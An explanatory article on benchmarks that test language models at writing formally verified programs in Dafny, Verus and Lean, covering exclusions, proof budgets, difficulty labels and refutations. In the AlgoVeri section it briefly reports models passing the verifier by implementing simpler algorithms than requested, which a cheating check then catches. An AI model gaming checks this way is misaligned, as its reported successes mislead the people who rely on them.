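A benchmark's scores are not evidence of whether models can handle a feature it leaves out. VeriContest, for example, has no Java exceptions or Python dictionaries. In VeriCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a complete specification for a function that updates a Python dictionary, along with a program that Nagini accepted. Someone who saw only VeriContest's scores might guess that models would fail on those features too.

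## Data structures that are hard to specify and prove

Complex data structures kept almost as many problems out of VeriContest as unsupported language features did. Xie and colleagues give priority queues, binary search trees and balanced trees as examples. Their agent excluded 897 problems for this reason at screening. Another 95 passed screening, but the agent and human experts could not finish the proofs in the time allowed. These account for 27% of the failed attempts.

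The binary search from LeetCode 34 only reads its array, but a program that uses a data structure also changes it, perhaps thousands of times. Each operation works only if the earlier ones left the structure in a valid state. The proof has to define "valid" and show that every operation keeps the structure valid.

### Inserting a number into a priority queue

A priority queue stores a collection of numbers and can quickly return the smallest. Programmers usually implement it as a binary heap, which is an array that the program treats as a tree. The element at position 0 is the root, and the parent of the element at position i is at position (i − 1)/2, rounded down. In the heap [2, 5, 3, 9, 6], the root 2 has the children 5 and 3, and 5 has the children 9 and 6.

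The proof needs two definitions that binary search did not:

- The abstract view is the mathematical object that the stored data represents. Here it is the multiset {2, 3, 5, 6, 9}, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeated elements count.
- The representation invariant is a condition that the stored data must satisfy between operations. Here, each parent must be no larger than its children.

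Viewing the queue as a multiset keeps the specification short. Inserting x must add one copy of x. Removing the minimum must return the smallest element and delete one copy of it. Anyone verifying a program that uses the queue can work from these two statements and ignore the array.

To insert 1, the program puts it at the end of the array, then swaps it with its parent for as long as the parent is larger:

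| Step | Array | Parent larger than child |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [2, 5, 3, 9, 6] | None |
| Append 1 | [2, 5, 3, 9, 6, 1] | 3 above 1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | [2, 5, 1, 9, 6, 3] | 2 above 1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | [1, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3] | None |

The proof has to show that the array contains the right multiset of numbers and that they are in the right order. Overwriting the whole array with 1s would satisfy the order but lose the other numbers, while stopping after appending the 1 would give the right multiset in the wrong order.

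The multiset is the easier part, because swapping two elements doesn't change it. The order is harder, because the representation invariant is false while the loop runs and so can't serve as the loop invariant. If i is the current position of the new number, this weaker statement about the order works:

- every parent is no larger than its children, except that the parent of position i may be larger than the element at i;
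- the parent of position i is no larger than the children of position i.

The second condition is easy to overlook. After the first swap, 1 sits between 2 above it and 3 below it. The next swap moves 2 down to directly above 3. This is fine because 2 is less than 3, but the first condition alone doesn't imply that. Without the second condition, the verifier would reject a correct program.

Verifying removal of the minimum also requires proving that the root is the smallest element in the whole heap. The invariant compares parents only with their children, so the proof has to use induction along the path from each element up to the root. In the final array, for example, 3 is at least its parent 2, which is at least the root 1.

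All the operations share one representation invariant. If the author strengthens it to make removal easier to prove, insertion has to maintain the stronger version too.

### Choosing the view

The same structure can have several views, and some make the proof much harder than others. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a ring buffer, a queue in a fixed-size array that wraps around from the last slot to the first. Suppose the array has five slots, the queue starts at slot 3, and the next free slot is 1. If slots 3, 4 and 0 hold 4, 9 and 7, the queue is [4, 9, 7].

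A good view consists of this sequence and the capacity, so that adding an element just appends it to the sequence. The language model that Sun and colleagues used sometimes wrote a view that copied the whole array and both positions instead, which forces the specification of every operation to handle the wrap-around. Their system therefore asks the model to make its first view more abstract.

The model also improved on one of the experts' views. The experts represented a bitmap, which stores many yes-or-no values in blocks of 64 bits, as a two-dimensional array of blocks and bits, with several auxiliary functions. The model used one long sequence of bits and didn't need them.

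### Missing support and long proofs

Designers who exclude data structures often don't distinguish between those the verifier doesn't support and those whose proofs would take too long, although the two problems have different remedies.

Support can mean a library. If the verifier comes with a specified priority queue, a proof can assume what insertion and removal do. Otherwise, someone has to verify a heap before starting on the actual problem. Support can also mean a way to express how the parts of a structure refer to each other. In Rust, each value normally has a single owner, which suits a tree whose nodes own their children but not a doubly linked list, where each element is reachable from both of its neighbours.

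Other structures are hard only because they take a long time to verify. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents 37 verified algorithms, mostly on graphs and geometry, and gives the development time of each in days, even with a language model's help.

Xie and colleagues don't split the 897 exclusions in this way. They describe priority queues and binary search trees as unsupported by Verus, but Sun and colleagues verified a map built on a binary search tree in Verus. So some of the 897 problems could probably have been proved with more effort. This is even more likely for some of the 95 later failures, because the agent had already judged that Verus could express those problems.

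VeriContest's screening as a whole raised the share of problems that LeetCode tags "array" from 58.5% in the original pool to 72.6% among those that passed.

### Verifying whole modules in Verus

Sun and colleagues tested their system, VeriStruct, on eleven Rust modules. Most implement data structures, such as a ring buffer, a bitmap and a map based on a search tree, and a few involve concurrency. Each has 5 to 21 functions, including test functions. VeriStruct receives finished code and tests, which it may not change, and writes the views, representation invariants (called type invariants in Verus), specifications and proofs.

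A planning step first decides which of these a module needs. The language model writes three candidates for each one, and the system keeps the candidate that lets Verus verify the most functions. The system then runs up to five rounds of repair, with separate instructions for each common type of error.

The tests guard against specifications that are too loose. Verus has to prove the assertions in the tests, and for the functions that the tests call, it can use only their specifications. If the specification of "add" doesn't guarantee that the new element is in the queue, a test that checks for it will fail. The repair step then tries to strengthen that specification. A loose specification can still get through if no test exposes the gap.

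| System | Model | Modules verified (of 11) | Functions verified (of 129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStruct | o1 | 10 | 128 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 102 |
| Repeated prompting with error messages | o1 | 4 | 52 |

VeriStruct failed only on the module for a single node of a binary search tree, where it verified 11 of the 12 functions. It verified the largest module, a tree-based map with 21 functions, in about 20 seconds, so the number of functions is a poor guide to difficulty.

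These results show that Verus can handle quite complex structures, and the models involved are now more than a year old. But some of the modules came from the Verus repository, so their designs probably already suited the verifier. A model working from a VeriContest description would have to come up with such a design itself.

### The same algorithms in three languages

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to VeriContest and uses textbook algorithms because they are hard to verify. Its 77 problems include heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths, maximum flow and Gaussian elimination. The model receives a description and a formal specification and writes the program and the proof, so AlgoVeri doesn't test whether models can write specifications.

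Each AlgoVeri problem has matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Zhao and colleagues show why this matters with the longest increasing subsequence problem, where a program must find the length of the longest increasing sequence of values that can be picked from a list without reordering it. For [3, 1, 4, 2, 5], the answer is 3 (3, 4, 5). In an earlier benchmark, VeriCoding, the Dafny and Verus specifications require only that the answer lie between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 passes. VeriCoding's Lean specification requires the correct answer. All three AlgoVeri specifications require that the list contain an increasing subsequence of the returned length and none that is longer.

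Matching specifications can take different amounts of work to implement and prove in different languages. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, whereas Verus programs use fixed-size integers and must follow Rust's ownership rules. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shared specifications are unnatural in Lean, which may make the Lean proofs harder.

After the verifier accepts a solution, a language model checks that it uses the requested algorithm and doesn't cheat. In the table, the first number in each cell is how many of the 77 solutions the verifier accepted, and the second is how many also passed this check:

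| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1, with 8 repair rounds | 38 / 33 | 11 / 9 | 18 / 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1, with 15 repair rounds | 43 / 31 | 20 / 19 | 7 / 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, with 15 repair rounds each | 34 / 22 | 10 / 8 | 20 / 11 |

The drop between the two numbers is partly due to models verifying simpler algorithms than requested. For example, a model might implement union-find, which tracks which elements belong to the same group, without the step that shortens its search paths.

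The models did reasonably well on basic data structures and sorting but much worse on advanced data structures and graph algorithms, especially in Verus and Lean. They solved almost none of the hardest graph problems in Verus, Lean or Dafny, so Dafny's greater automation did not make up for the difficulty of the proofs.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this pattern to properties that involve a whole structure. A red-black tree is a binary search tree, with smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. Each node is also red or black, and every path from the root to the bottom must contain the same number of black nodes, which helps keep the tree balanced. Insertion uses rotations, which rearrange a few neighbouring nodes. Proving that a rotation keeps the values in order involves only those nodes and the subtrees attached to them, whereas proving that a complete insertion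 keeps the black count equal involves every path in the tree.

Maximum flow is harder still to specify. The program returns one number, the most that can flow through a network from a source to a destination. The postcondition is that some flow of that size stays within the capacity of every connection, and that no valid flow is larger. The program doesn't return the flow itself, so the proof has to supply it.

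The algorithms explain only part of the gap between languages. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash corrected most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds, then worked on the logic. In Verus, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds, and in Lean the model often cited lemmas that don't exist. A low score on trees in Verus may therefore be partly due to trouble with the language's syntax and types.

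### Newer agents on AlgoVeri

By August 2026, agents were solving far more of AlgoVeri in Lean. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to $30 and three hours per problem, and told them which algorithm or running time to aim for. With no special method, the agents solved 26 to 30 of the 77 problems, compared with 9 for GPT-5.3 Codex in the earlier test. Newer models, better tools and larger budgets may all have contributed.

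The P³ method has an agent sketch the program and proof together before writing either in full. This raised the scores to between 30 and 37 problems solved, with Claude Opus 4.7 solving the most at 37 (48%).

Deleting a value from a type of red-black tree shows why such planning helps. One agent wrote the program first and then tried to prove it correct. It used the usual method, which removes the node and repairs the tree around it, and wrote 6,344 lines without completing the proof. The P³ agent compared this method with rebuilding the tree from its remaining values, and chose to rebuild. The main fact to prove about the values is then that one list is a rearrangement of another. The agent finished in 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes.

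Rebuilding is presumably slower on a large tree because it handles every value. But the abstract view is the same after either method, so both satisfy a specification based on that view. The agent's success on this problem is not evidence that it could have verified the usual method.

Scores are higher when the program is already written. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, had GPT-5.2 write the AlgoVeri programs and checked them by hand. Their small model, trained for this kind of proof, then proved 62.3% of them correct in Lean. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (October 2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, reported solving up to 100% of the problems in single-function Lean benchmarks, a group that includes AlgoVeri. They too supplied programs that a model had written and people had checked. In such tests, the prover doesn't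 have to make the choice that mattered so much for the red-black tree, because the supplied program already includes it.

### Recursive types in Lean and pointers in Rust

In Lean, a tree is normally a recursive type, either empty or a node with a value and two smaller trees. A function can handle these two cases by calling itself on the smaller trees, and a proof by induction can follow the same cases. Lists work the same way, since a list is either empty or a first element followed by a shorter list.

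Reversing the list 1, 2, 3 is easier to verify in a Lean function than in code that changes pointers. The Lean function can reverse the rest of the list, 2, 3, and put 1 at the end. The proof assumes that the function works on the shorter list and shows that it then works on the whole one. The usual pointer version changes the links one at a time. Halfway through, 2 points back to 1, and 3 is still in a separate chain. The proof has to show that the two chains never share an element, that together they contain every element, and that changing one link leaves the others unchanged.

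Rust's ownership rules can remove much of this burden when each element owns the next, and AEGIS uses the same idea for trees. The rules help less when nodes are shared and mutable, as in LeetCode's tree problems, or when nodes also point back to their parents. Benchmark designers using Verus may therefore have to exclude or rewrite a tree problem that would be routine in Lean.

Some proofs about recursive types take extra work, even for lists. Li and colleagues compare two Lean functions that find the largest number in a list. One takes the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest. For [3, 8, 5], it compares 3 with 8, the maximum of [8, 5]. Induction works here with the original specification unchanged. The other function goes through the list, keeping the largest number so far. When only [5] is left, that number is 8, which isn't in the remaining list, so the original specification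 no longer fits. The proof needs a more general statement that covers any starting value, much as a loop needs an invariant.

Keeping a tree balanced is still difficult even with recursive types. The unfinished 6,344-line attempt at red-black deletion was in Lean, where the agent had no pointers to reason about.

The priority queue could also be a recursive type in Lean. The invariant would then be that the root is no larger than the roots of its two subtrees and that both subtrees are heaps. The proof would no longer involve array positions. A benchmark that requires an array removes this advantage, so a designer who wants to compare languages has to decide whether the problem should specify how the data is stored.

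## How much proof effort the designers allow

Xie and colleagues allowed about 40 minutes for each problem that passed screening. For the first 20, their coding agent, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, worked alone. If it had no accepted proof by then, a human expert either gave it specific advice or finished the proof by hand. If there was still no accepted proof after another 20 minutes, the team dropped the problem.

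This construction budget limits time but not proof length. The median problem in VeriContest has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, but the longest proof has 1,769 lines. The agent also started with reusable lemmas, proof templates and an index of example proofs sorted by type of algorithm, all of which the team had built from its 91 seed problems. A problem that resembled one of the seeds therefore probably had a better chance of being proved than an equally hard one that didn't.

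### Why 354 problems ran out of time

| What the proof involved | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a greedy or dynamic-programming answer is optimal | 159 | 45% |
| Complex data structures | 95 | 27% |
| Mathematics and number theory | 82 | 23% |
| Matrices | 18 | 5% |

A greedy algorithm builds its answer by making the choice that looks best at each step, and it never revises a choice. The code is often very short. Suppose a program receives a list of meetings, sorted by end time, and must return the largest number that can take place in one room without overlapping. A meeting may start when another ends.

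```
count = 0, free = 0
for each meeting (start, end):
    if start >= free:
        count = count + 1
        free = end
```

If the meetings run from 1 to 5, 4 to 6 and 5 to 9, the program takes the first, skips the second because the room is busy until 5, and takes the third, so the answer is 2.

It isn't obvious that this always works, because similar rules fail. Taking the shortest meeting first, which sounds just as sensible, would choose the one from 4 to 6 here. That meeting overlaps with both of the others, so the answer would be 1.

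The postcondition has two parts: some selection of `count` meetings has no overlaps, and no selection without overlaps is larger. The first part is fairly easy, because the proof can keep a record of the meetings that the program took. The second part is about selections that the program never looked at. Thirty meetings have more than a billion possible selections, so the proof needs an argument that covers all of them at once. This loop invariant provides one. Among the meetings processed so far:

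- some selection of `count` meetings has no overlaps and ends at `free`;
- no selection without overlaps has more than `count` meetings;
- every selection of `count` meetings without overlaps ends at `free` or later.

(An empty selection counts as ending at 0.)

The third statement is the hard one to think of. Suppose the next meeting starts before `free`, so the program skips it. A selection of `count` + 1 meetings would have to include the skipped meeting, because of the second statement. The skipped meeting ends last, since the list is sorted, so the other `count` meetings would have to end by the time it starts, which is before `free`. The third statement rules this out.

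If the next meeting starts at `free` or later, the program takes it. A selection with more meetings than the new count would still have more than the old count without this meeting, which the second statement rules out. Any selection with exactly the new count must include this meeting, so it ends when this meeting ends, and the third statement still holds.

Selections don't appear in the code, so whoever writes the proof has to define them, for example as sequences of positions in the list, and prove lemmas about what happens when a meeting is removed from a selection. Most of the work goes into these definitions and lemmas.

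Dynamic programming solves smaller versions of a problem first, stores the answers and combines them. The proof has to show that each stored answer is the best possible for its smaller problem, which again means comparing it with every alternative. A designer could avoid most of this work by writing the specification as the same formula that the program uses to fill its table, but then a mistake in the formula would go unnoticed. Xie and colleagues avoid specifications that follow one particular method, which probably accounts for some of the 159 failures.

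Proofs about number theory are hard for a different reason. A program that tests whether n is prime can stop looking for divisors at √n, because if n = a × b, the smaller factor is at most √n. The programmer can rely on this fact without writing it down, but the proof has to establish it, which is difficult because SMT solvers are unreliable at reasoning about products of two unknown numbers.

### Failure rates by difficulty

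Xie and colleagues don't report how often proofs failed at each difficulty level, but the rates can be calculated from their other figures. They made 953 attempts on LeetCode problems, and 16.3% of those problems were labeled "Hard", which makes 155. The finished benchmark has 61 Hard problems, so the other 94 must have failed, a failure rate of 61%. The same calculation gives the other rows. The shares and accepted counts are published, and the rest are derived from them.

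| Label or rating | Share of the site's attempts | Attempted (derived) | Accepted | Failed (derived) | Failure rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 40.2% | 383 | 359 | 24 | 6% |
| LeetCode Medium | 43.5% | 415 | 302 | 113 | 27% |
| LeetCode Hard | 16.3% | 155 | 61 | 94 | 61% |
| Codeforces 800–1000 | 42.5% | 173 | 158 | 15 | 9% |
| Codeforces 1100–1300 | 28.3% | 115 | 72 | 43 | 37% |
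| Codeforces 1400–1900 | 29.2% | 119 | 54 | 65 | 55% |

The time limit removed more than half of the hardest problems but few of the easiest. The 61 remaining Hard problems are not typical of LeetCode's Hard problems, so a system's proof score on them probably overstates how well it would do on Hard problems in general.

The labels describe programming difficulty, which doesn't always match verification difficulty. Even among the Easy problems, about one in sixteen ran out of time.

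### A ceiling tied to one date

VeriContest includes a problem only if an agent and a few experts, working in 2026, can prove it quickly. A later agent that is at least as good as that team, and has as much time, should therefore be able to prove nearly everything in the set. Two such agents would both score close to 100% on the proof task, even if one were much better than the other.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that much harder problems would often need unsupported features or "proofs beyond the current capabilities of coding agents and human experts". Serbanuta and colleagues soon used a newer agent to prove the whole set in Lean. They allowed three hours per theorem, but nine in ten took less than nine minutes and the slowest took 70 minutes.

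The ceiling matters less for a system that works under tighter limits than the builders did. The ten models in the main VeriContest results had one attempt at each proof and no feedback from Verus. This can explain why they scored low even though an older model, with feedback and expert help, had already solved the set. The ceiling is also less strict for the end-to-end task. The team's reviews and tests found 132 specifications that needed correcting, so a system that only matched the agent that helped build the benchmark would not solve everything.

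A longer construction budget would raise the ceiling, but expert time is expensive. Three more expert hours on each of the 354 failed problems would add up to 1,062 hours, or about half a working year. Having each new agent retry the failed problems, with experts only reviewing the results, would be cheaper. The ceiling would then rise as agents improved, though the set would still contain only problems that some agent or expert had proved.

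A benchmark can require reference proofs and still be hard. Xie and colleagues list VerifyThisBench as another benchmark with reference proofs, and models failed nearly all of its tasks at the first attempt. The combination of a reference proof and a short time limit keeps the hardest problems out of VeriContest.

### What a reference proof guarantees

The reference proof for a VeriContest problem shows that the task is possible, so a failure can be attributed to the system being tested. The proof also shows that the specification accepts at least one correct program, since the website's judge had accepted the code, but not that it rejects incorrect ones. Xie and colleagues found 73 postconditions that were too loose in problems whose proofs Verus had already accepted, 60 by running the postconditions on wrong outputs and 13 by reading them. A loose postcondition usually makes a proof easier,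 so the time limit may have favoured problems with this fault.

### Benchmarks without reference proofs

Designers who don't require a reference proof can include any problem they can specify and build much larger sets. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and a model has to write the program and the proof for each. Writing reference proofs for all of them would have taken experts more than 4,000 hours at 20 minutes per proof.

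The designers kept specifications that are incomplete, contradictory or don't compile, because repairing specifications is part of real verification work. Their experiments used only the 10,868 specifications that passed compilation and quality checks. Such checks can miss contradictions. For example, a specification may compile even if its postcondition requires a result both above 5 and below 3, which no program can satisfy.

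Nine models between them solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, excluding one large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications. They had five attempts on most tasks. Some of the unsolved 73% of Lean tasks must have been too hard for the models of 2025, and some may be impossible, but nobody knows how many there are of each. The successes are uncertain too, because when Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

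CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems in Lean that come from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It leaves all the proofs to the model. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with three coding agents and found four problems that could not be completed as given. One has a faulty helper function, another lacks a precondition, and the other two depend on conjectures that were unproved when the audit appeared in May 2026.

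One of those two is about the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. From 6, the sequence goes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The task is to return the odd numbers in the sequence for any starting number. A programmer can write this in a few lines that pass every test, but proving that the program always finishes requires proving that the sequence reaches 1 from every starting number, which is the Collatz conjecture. The other task asks for the nth Fibonacci number that is prime, and nobody had proved that there are infinitely many of those. Requiring a reference proof, with any time limit, would have excluded both problems.

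Such a requirement would have been less effective against CLEVER's faulty specifications, which the audit found in 80 of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues report that the proof stage exposed only about half of them. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 34 of the 80 problems, more often when the mistake had loosened the specification.

In VERINA, Ye and colleagues made reference proofs optional because Lean can check a model's proof without one. They wrote proofs for 46 of the 189 tasks, partly to check the tasks' quality. In the other 143, the reference code might not satisfy the reference specification. In December of the same year, Shanker (2025) announced in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* that Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, had proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23. A statement with a valid proof can't be disproved, so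 if the tasks had not changed in the meantime, all 23 were among the 143 without reference proofs, about one in six of them.

With 23 false statements, even a perfect prover could prove at most 166 of the 189, or 88%. This limit hardly mattered in the original tests, where the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, proved 4.9% on the first attempt, but among high-scoring systems a few impossible tasks can outweigh any real difference in ability.

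### Accepting a proof or a refutation

Designers can allow for false statements by giving credit for disproving them. Ganguly and colleagues count a task as resolved if Lean accepts a proof of either the statement or its negation. A rejection by Verus would not show that a statement is false, because the solver may have failed to find a proof.

When the program and the specification are fixed, one input can be enough to refute the claim that the program meets the specification. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives an example from VERINA, where the program has to return the k most frequent numbers in a list. For the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and k = 2, the numbers 4 and 1 both occur twice. The postcondition requires 4 to come first in the answer because it appears first in the list. The reference program's output for this list doesn't satisfy the postcondition, so the claim is false. Someone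 still has to decide whether to correct the program or the specification.

Ganguly and colleagues used this rule to test EasyProver, a system in which an AI agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents. EasyProver resolved all 189 VERINA tasks. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from existing verification projects, it proved 588, refuted 9 and left 3 unresolved. Counting only proofs would have given a score of 98% without showing that 9 of the other 12 conditions were false.

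The same rule allows a benchmark to include a statement before anyone has proved or refuted it, which avoids VeriContest's ceiling. In AEGIS, the collection of translated Rust programs, an agent writes statements about each program and EasyProver then tries to prove or refute them. In a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each, EasyProver proved 1,054, left 943 unresolved and didn't attempt the other three. The proof rate was 67% on LeetCode's Easy problems and 38% on its Hard ones.

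This leaves plenty of room for better systems, but nobody knows how much. As Ganguly and colleagues put it, an unresolved task "gives no signal". EasyProver refuted none of the statements in the sample, which suggests that most of the unresolved ones are true. This is only weak evidence, because the team had already removed statements written to be false and those for which an automatic search had found a counterexample. The rule also doesn't help with a task like the Collatz one, where refuting the statement may be as infeasible as proving it.

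Refutations are also harder to use when the model writes more of the answer. If the model is given a specification and has to write the program, one faulty program doesn't show that the task is impossible. A refutation has to show that no program could meet the specification, for example by finding a valid input for which the postcondition accepts no output. In end-to-end synthesis, the model also writes the specification, so there is no fixed statement to refute.

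An agent can still report that a task seems impossible and explain why. Serbanuta and colleagues let their agents give up on a theorem this way. Sosso and colleagues did the same in their audit and sent the findings to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed and accepted all of them. But such a report is an argument rather than a proof, so a benchmark that relies on it needs people to check the disputed tasks.

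## Where problems come from and what their difficulty labels measure

Benchmark designers usually take their problems from programming exercises, interview practice, contests or earlier benchmarks, and often keep the difficulty labels that came with them. Most of these labels describe how hard it is for a person to write a program that passes tests, but proving the program correct can be hard for different reasons.

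Thakur, Lee and colleagues, in *CLEVER*, use short Python exercises. They require a specification that matches a hidden reference, then a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, mostly use LeetCode problems, many of which resemble job interview questions. The table sets these two benchmarks beside three others:

| Source of the problems | Benchmark | Size | Language or tool | What the system writes |
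|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises | CLEVER | 161 problems | Lean | Specification, program, proof |
| Interview problems, plus some written by a model | VeriEquivBench | 2,389 problems | Dafny | Specification, program, proof |
| Interview and contest problems | VeriContest | 1,006 problems | Verus | Specification, program, proof |
| Contests in verification | VerifyThisBench | 154 tasks | Seven tools, including Dafny and Verus | Specification, program, proof |
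| Earlier benchmarks, exercises and library documentation | Vericoding benchmark | 12,504 specifications | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Program, proof |

The vericoding benchmark is by far the largest, but it supplies the specification, so it doesn't test end-to-end synthesis. It also includes the Lean tasks from CLEVER and VERINA, and VeriEquivBench, VeriContest and AEGIS all draw on LeetCode. A system that does well on several of these benchmarks may therefore be solving many of the same problems.

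### What makes each source hard

The program in a short exercise is usually a few lines long, so most of the difficulty is in the specification and the proof. That difficulty varies enormously. CLEVER's task about the Collatz sequence comes from the same set of exercises as tasks a beginner could both program and prove.

Interview problems involve more algorithms and data structures. Zeng and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to convert 2,869 LeetCode problems to Dafny and ended up with 2,174. They also had the model write about 1,900 new problems by combining tags, such as a data structure and an algorithm. They kept 300 for which the model's Python program passed at least 85% of the model's tests, and 215 of these are in the benchmark. This filter favours problems that Claude 4 Sonnet could already program.

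In VeriEquivBench, the program must satisfy the specification, and the specification must allow only the program's output. A model also translates the specification back into English to check that it fits the original description. With four attempts per problem, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 75.8% of CloverBench, an older set of simple Dafny programs, but on only 4.8% of the VeriEquivBench problems that a model had written. The 4.8% isn't evidence about the LeetCode problems, which make up 91% of the benchmark and weren't part of that test. The highest possible score is also unclear, because only 161 of the 2,389 problems have a specification known to meet the benchmark's standard.

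Contest problems often depend on a mathematical observation, such as the rule of taking the meeting that ends first. Once a competitor has found it, the program may need only a simple loop or some arithmetic, but the proof has to show that the observation is true. *AxDafny* (2026) uses contest problems in Dafny too, and reports results separately for easy, medium and hard ones.

Deng and colleagues took the tasks in VerifyThisBench from 41 verification contest challenges set between 2011 and 2024. The contest organisers designed the challenges to involve proofs and meant each one for a 90-minute session. The descriptions often include pseudocode, so the model doesn't have to invent the algorithm. Many tasks build on earlier ones, and the model continues from its last attempt at the previous task, even if that attempt failed.

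Some of the difficulty in VerifyThisBench came from the tools. The best model of 2025, o3-mini, passed 3.6% of the tasks at the first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of error messages, and many outputs failed to compile. Deng and colleagues also made 481 easier tasks by removing parts of human solutions and asking models to fill them in. No model passed more than 2.5% of these at the first attempt or 16.0% after feedback. If inventing the solution had been the main obstacle, having most of it written should have helped more.

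### Labels made for programmers

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) provides a large test of whether programmers' difficulty labels predict success at verification. It starts from TACO, a collection of problems from LeetCode, Codeforces, HackerRank and other sites, with Python solutions and difficulty labels. For each problem, a language model writes a Dafny specification and tests, then a program and a proof. It uses error messages to repair the program and proof, but may not weaken the specification.

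| TACO label | Problems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,456 | 47.1% |
| Medium | 1,353 | 25.0% |
| Medium hard | 1,801 | 25.0% |
| Hard | 1,256 | 20.7% |
| Very hard | 537 | 19.9% |

(The successes behind these rates, including those on unlabelled problems, add up to 4,417, but the finished dataset has only 2,751 programs. The rates are therefore better for comparing levels than for estimating how many problems ended up verified.)

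The Easy label is informative, since problems with harder labels were solved only about half as often. Even so, more than half of the Easy problems went unsolved. The other four labels add little information. Replacing all the Medium problems in a benchmark with Very hard ones should lower the success rate by only five percentage points.

LeetCode's labels seem to have predicted failure much better during the construction of VeriContest than TACO's did in ATLAS. VeriContest's derived failure rate rose from 6% for Easy to 61% for Hard. One likely reason for the difference is that TACO combines problems from several websites, which may rate difficulty differently. Another is that VeriContest's agent had already removed problems that didn't suit Verus. ATLAS had no such screening, so a problem could fail because of an awkward specification or awkward data types. If such failures are about equally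 common at every level, they make the levels' failure rates more similar.

Topic labels have similar limits. In ATLAS, problems tagged as data structures had the highest success rate of any topic, 14.1%, and range queries had the lowest, 4.4%. (All the topic rates are below those in the table, so they must have a different base, and only their order is useful here.) The data structures tag is meant to help students choose which topic to practise, and it probably covers many problems that need nothing more complex than an array. That could explain why these problems had the highest success rate in ATLAS, while complex data structures accounted for 27% of failed attempts in VeriContest.

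### Labels based on the code

A designer can also measure the program itself. Zeng and colleagues use cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. For a simple program, it is one plus the number of loops and branches.

Programs with the same complexity can need very different proofs, as three examples from earlier sections show. The first binary search in LeetCode 34, the program that schedules meetings, and a simple program for the Collatz task each have one loop and one branch, so each has a complexity of 3. The Collatz program repeats a step until it reaches 1, checking each time whether the number is even. The binary search needs a short invariant, the scheduler needs an argument about every possible selection of meetings, and the Collatz program needs a proof that nobody had found when Sosso and colleagues audited the task.

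Zeng and colleagues report an average complexity of 5.63 for VeriEquivBench, against 2.44 for DafnySynthesis, an older benchmark of 153 problems. The 5.63 covers only the problems that the model wrote. The LeetCode problems average 5.38, so the whole benchmark averages about 5.4. The 2.44 covers only the 50 Python exercises behind about a third of DafnySynthesis, and the larger collection behind the rest averages 2.78. VeriEquivBench's programs are therefore about twice as complex by either figure. More branches mean more cases for a proof to cover, but the measurements were made on Python programs and don't show how hard the proofs are.

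Length is another possible measure of difficulty. Bursuc and colleagues found that the length of a specification was a poor predictor of success in the vericoding benchmark. They give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state but has a very long proof. The length of the model's solution was a better predictor, with longer solutions failing more often. The same pattern appears in ATLAS, where successful programs for Easy problems averaged about 3,800 characters, while failed programs averaged between 6,500 and 7,300 at every difficulty level.

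For benchmarks that have reference proofs, the length of the reference proof is a safer measure of difficulty than the length of a model's solution. A designer doesn't know in advance how long a model's solution will be, and a failing model may keep adding text to try to repair the proof.

### Labels based on the proof

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, label 178 Dafny tasks by what the solution has to contain. They took the tasks from Dafny tutorials, an earlier benchmark and open-source projects, and wrote the English descriptions themselves. The table gives the share of tasks for which Dafny accepted the result:

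| Label | Tasks | What the solution contains | GPT-5.5, one attempt | GPT-5.5 in SkillForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 62 | A one-clause condition, or a function without loops | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 71 | Recursion, a nontrivial precondition or several postconditions | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| Hard | 45 | Loops with invariants, or lemmas with their own proofs | 37.8% | 77.8% |

With one attempt, the success rate falls by more than 20 points at each step, whereas TACO's labels hardly separated tasks above Easy. These rates slightly overstate how often solutions were correct, because some accepted programs differed in meaning from the reference. Across all tasks, Dafny accepted 62.4% of single attempts, but only 56.2% were both accepted and equivalent to the reference.

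SkillForge sorts Dafny's error messages by type and gives the model a specific prompt for each type. Removing one of these prompts can test whether the Hard label reflects a particular difficulty. When Liu and colleagues removed the prompt for writing loop invariants, the system solved 14 fewer tasks, 10 of them Hard. Only a quarter of the tasks in the set are Hard, so writing invariants seems to be a large part of what makes them hard.

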